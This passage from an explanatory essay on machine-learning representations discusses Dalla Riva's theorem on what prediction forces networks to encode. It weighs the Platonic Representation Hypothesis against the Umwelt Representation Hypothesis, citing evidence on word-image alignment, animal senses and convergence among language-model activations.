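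That may be too little to matter. Dalla Riva adds a hypothetical penalty of β for each bit of complexity in an encoding. When two equally likely states are the only possibilities, separating them adds one bit, so it is worthwhile only if β is below 0.0053. It isn't clear how closely real training follows such a rule, but the example shows how a model could predict almost perfectly while failing to distinguish states that really differ.

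A network can ignore other differences without doing worse on its training task, so getting better at the task wouldn't force it to learn them. In Williams's example, Poland has moved its capital but people still write "Warsaw", so the texts are the same as if it hadn't moved. In most of the orbit simulations, a planet's mass had almost no effect on its path. The shortest-path taxi rides contained no wrong turns, so the network's training loss didn't depend on what it would do after one.

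When a difference does show up in text, next-token training can teach it without labels. Dalla Riva trained small transformers on code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets, and measured how much worse they predicted code with shuffled brackets than valid code. The gap was −0.002 for a network trained on code without brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of the training code had brackets, and 0.78 when all of it did.

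The theorem is less helpful to structuralists than the word "encoding" suggests. Dalla Riva defines a trained network's encoding by its behaviour, so that two states share a code if the network makes the same predictions for both. Hidden activations may be evidence about this encoding, but they don't define it. The theorem also describes the best possible predictor, which training may not reach. Finally, it determines only which states have different codes. Two cities could have different codes even if the distance between the codes is unrelated to the distance between the cities.

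### One picture of reality or many

A bolder claim is that success pushes all capable systems towards the same internal structure. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, on which networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence is the growing similarity among larger networks that Gröger and colleagues later traced partly to chance. It appears even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. Ramidi and Scharp set out the three reasons that Huh's team gave for expecting convergence:

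- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.
- Larger networks are more likely to find a shared solution.
- Networks prefer simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly.

Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument, which assumes a world of separate events that each correspond to exactly one word and one picture. In that world, the measure of association behind the map-like arrangement of word vectors has the same values in text as in images. If a text network and an image network both learn vectors whose dot products approximate those values, their vectors will form the same arrangement, apart from a rotation.

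Real text and images don't fit this idealisation. Ramidi and Scharp's best counterexample is dragons. The English word "dragon" has a vector close to those for "serpent" and "monster", and the Portuguese word and pictures of dragons have similar neighbours. The networks share this structure even though dragons don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp therefore accept that representations from different sources share a structure, but reject the claim that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They take no position on whether the structure is accurate or whether the similarity is growing.

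There is good evidence for the part Ramidi and Scharp accept. They describe an experiment by Aho and colleagues in which a program started with 21 matched pairs of words and images and had to match two new words to two new images using only their similarities to those pairs. It was right about 80% of the time, and about 90% with 83 pairs. Ramidi and Scharp explain that when people come across things together, they tend to mention them together and photograph them together.

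Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, based on the fact that people produce the training data. An animal's Umwelt is the part of its surroundings that it can sense and act on, given its body and needs. Bosch and colleagues propose that systems share representations only where they face similar demands. For a network, these demands include its design, training data and objective. The networks in studies of convergence learned from photographs people took, categories people named and text people wrote, so similarities among them are unsurprising.

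Bosch and colleagues' main evidence is that systems differ in systematic ways. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see. Mantis shrimps have 16 types of light-sensitive cell, and humans have three types of colour receptor. Many image networks recognise objects mostly by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. They argue that such differences should be errors or signs of incomplete learning if the Platonic hypothesis is right, yet many of them help the animal survive.

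The animal examples are weaker evidence against the Platonic hypothesis than they seem, because the hypothesis concerns systems with plenty of data and capacity, and bees have little of either. Bosch and colleagues answer that a bee with a bigger brain and more data still wouldn't acquire human representations. This is plausible, since it would still have a bee's eyes and needs, but nobody can run the experiment.

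Evidence from language models also counts against a simple link between similarity and success. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the activations of open models from 2023 and 2024 on 800 problems, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The activations were more alike on problems that most of the models got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. In another comparison, networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained networks scored only 0.612, so the networks' design probably accounts for much of the similarity this score measures.

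Usama and Chang also trained probes on one model to predict whether another would answer correctly. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the probes relied on changed at most 5.5% of the models' answers. So models may make little use of information even when they share it.

Dalla Riva's theorem suggests how both hypotheses could be partly right. If two models predict the same training data as well as possible and use the simplest encodings that allow this, they must distinguish exactly the same states of the world. Their agreement then reflects the demands they share, as Bosch and colleagues would expect. Adding tasks can only increase the distinctions a model must make. If people kept adding tasks until every difference in the world affected some prediction, perfect models would all distinguish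 every state of the world. This is close to what Huh and colleagues expect, although the models could still arrange those distinctions differently.

Bosch and colleagues connect the dispute to an older one between realists, who judge a world model by its correspondence to reality, and pragmatists, who judge it by its usefulness. They favour pragmatism, but they appeal to usefulness for both the system and the investigator. They say a tiger's model is good if it helps the tiger hunt, and that pragmatism is the better outlook for neuroscientists because it suits how they work. The first claim is compatible with a structural account like Shea's, which counts only the correspondences to reality that help a system do its task.

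To separate the two hypotheses, Bosch and colleagues suggest training networks on data much further from human experience, such as echolocation or smell, with different designs and objectives. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, these networks should become more like ordinary ones as they grow and improve, and the remaining differences should look like noise. If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, the networks should form separate groups that researchers can predict from the demands on each network, and more data of the same kind shouldn't merge the groups. The test would need untrained networks as controls and a correction for size. Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis would also have to say in advance how much data and capacity are enough, or they could explain away any lasting difference by saying the networks were still too small.
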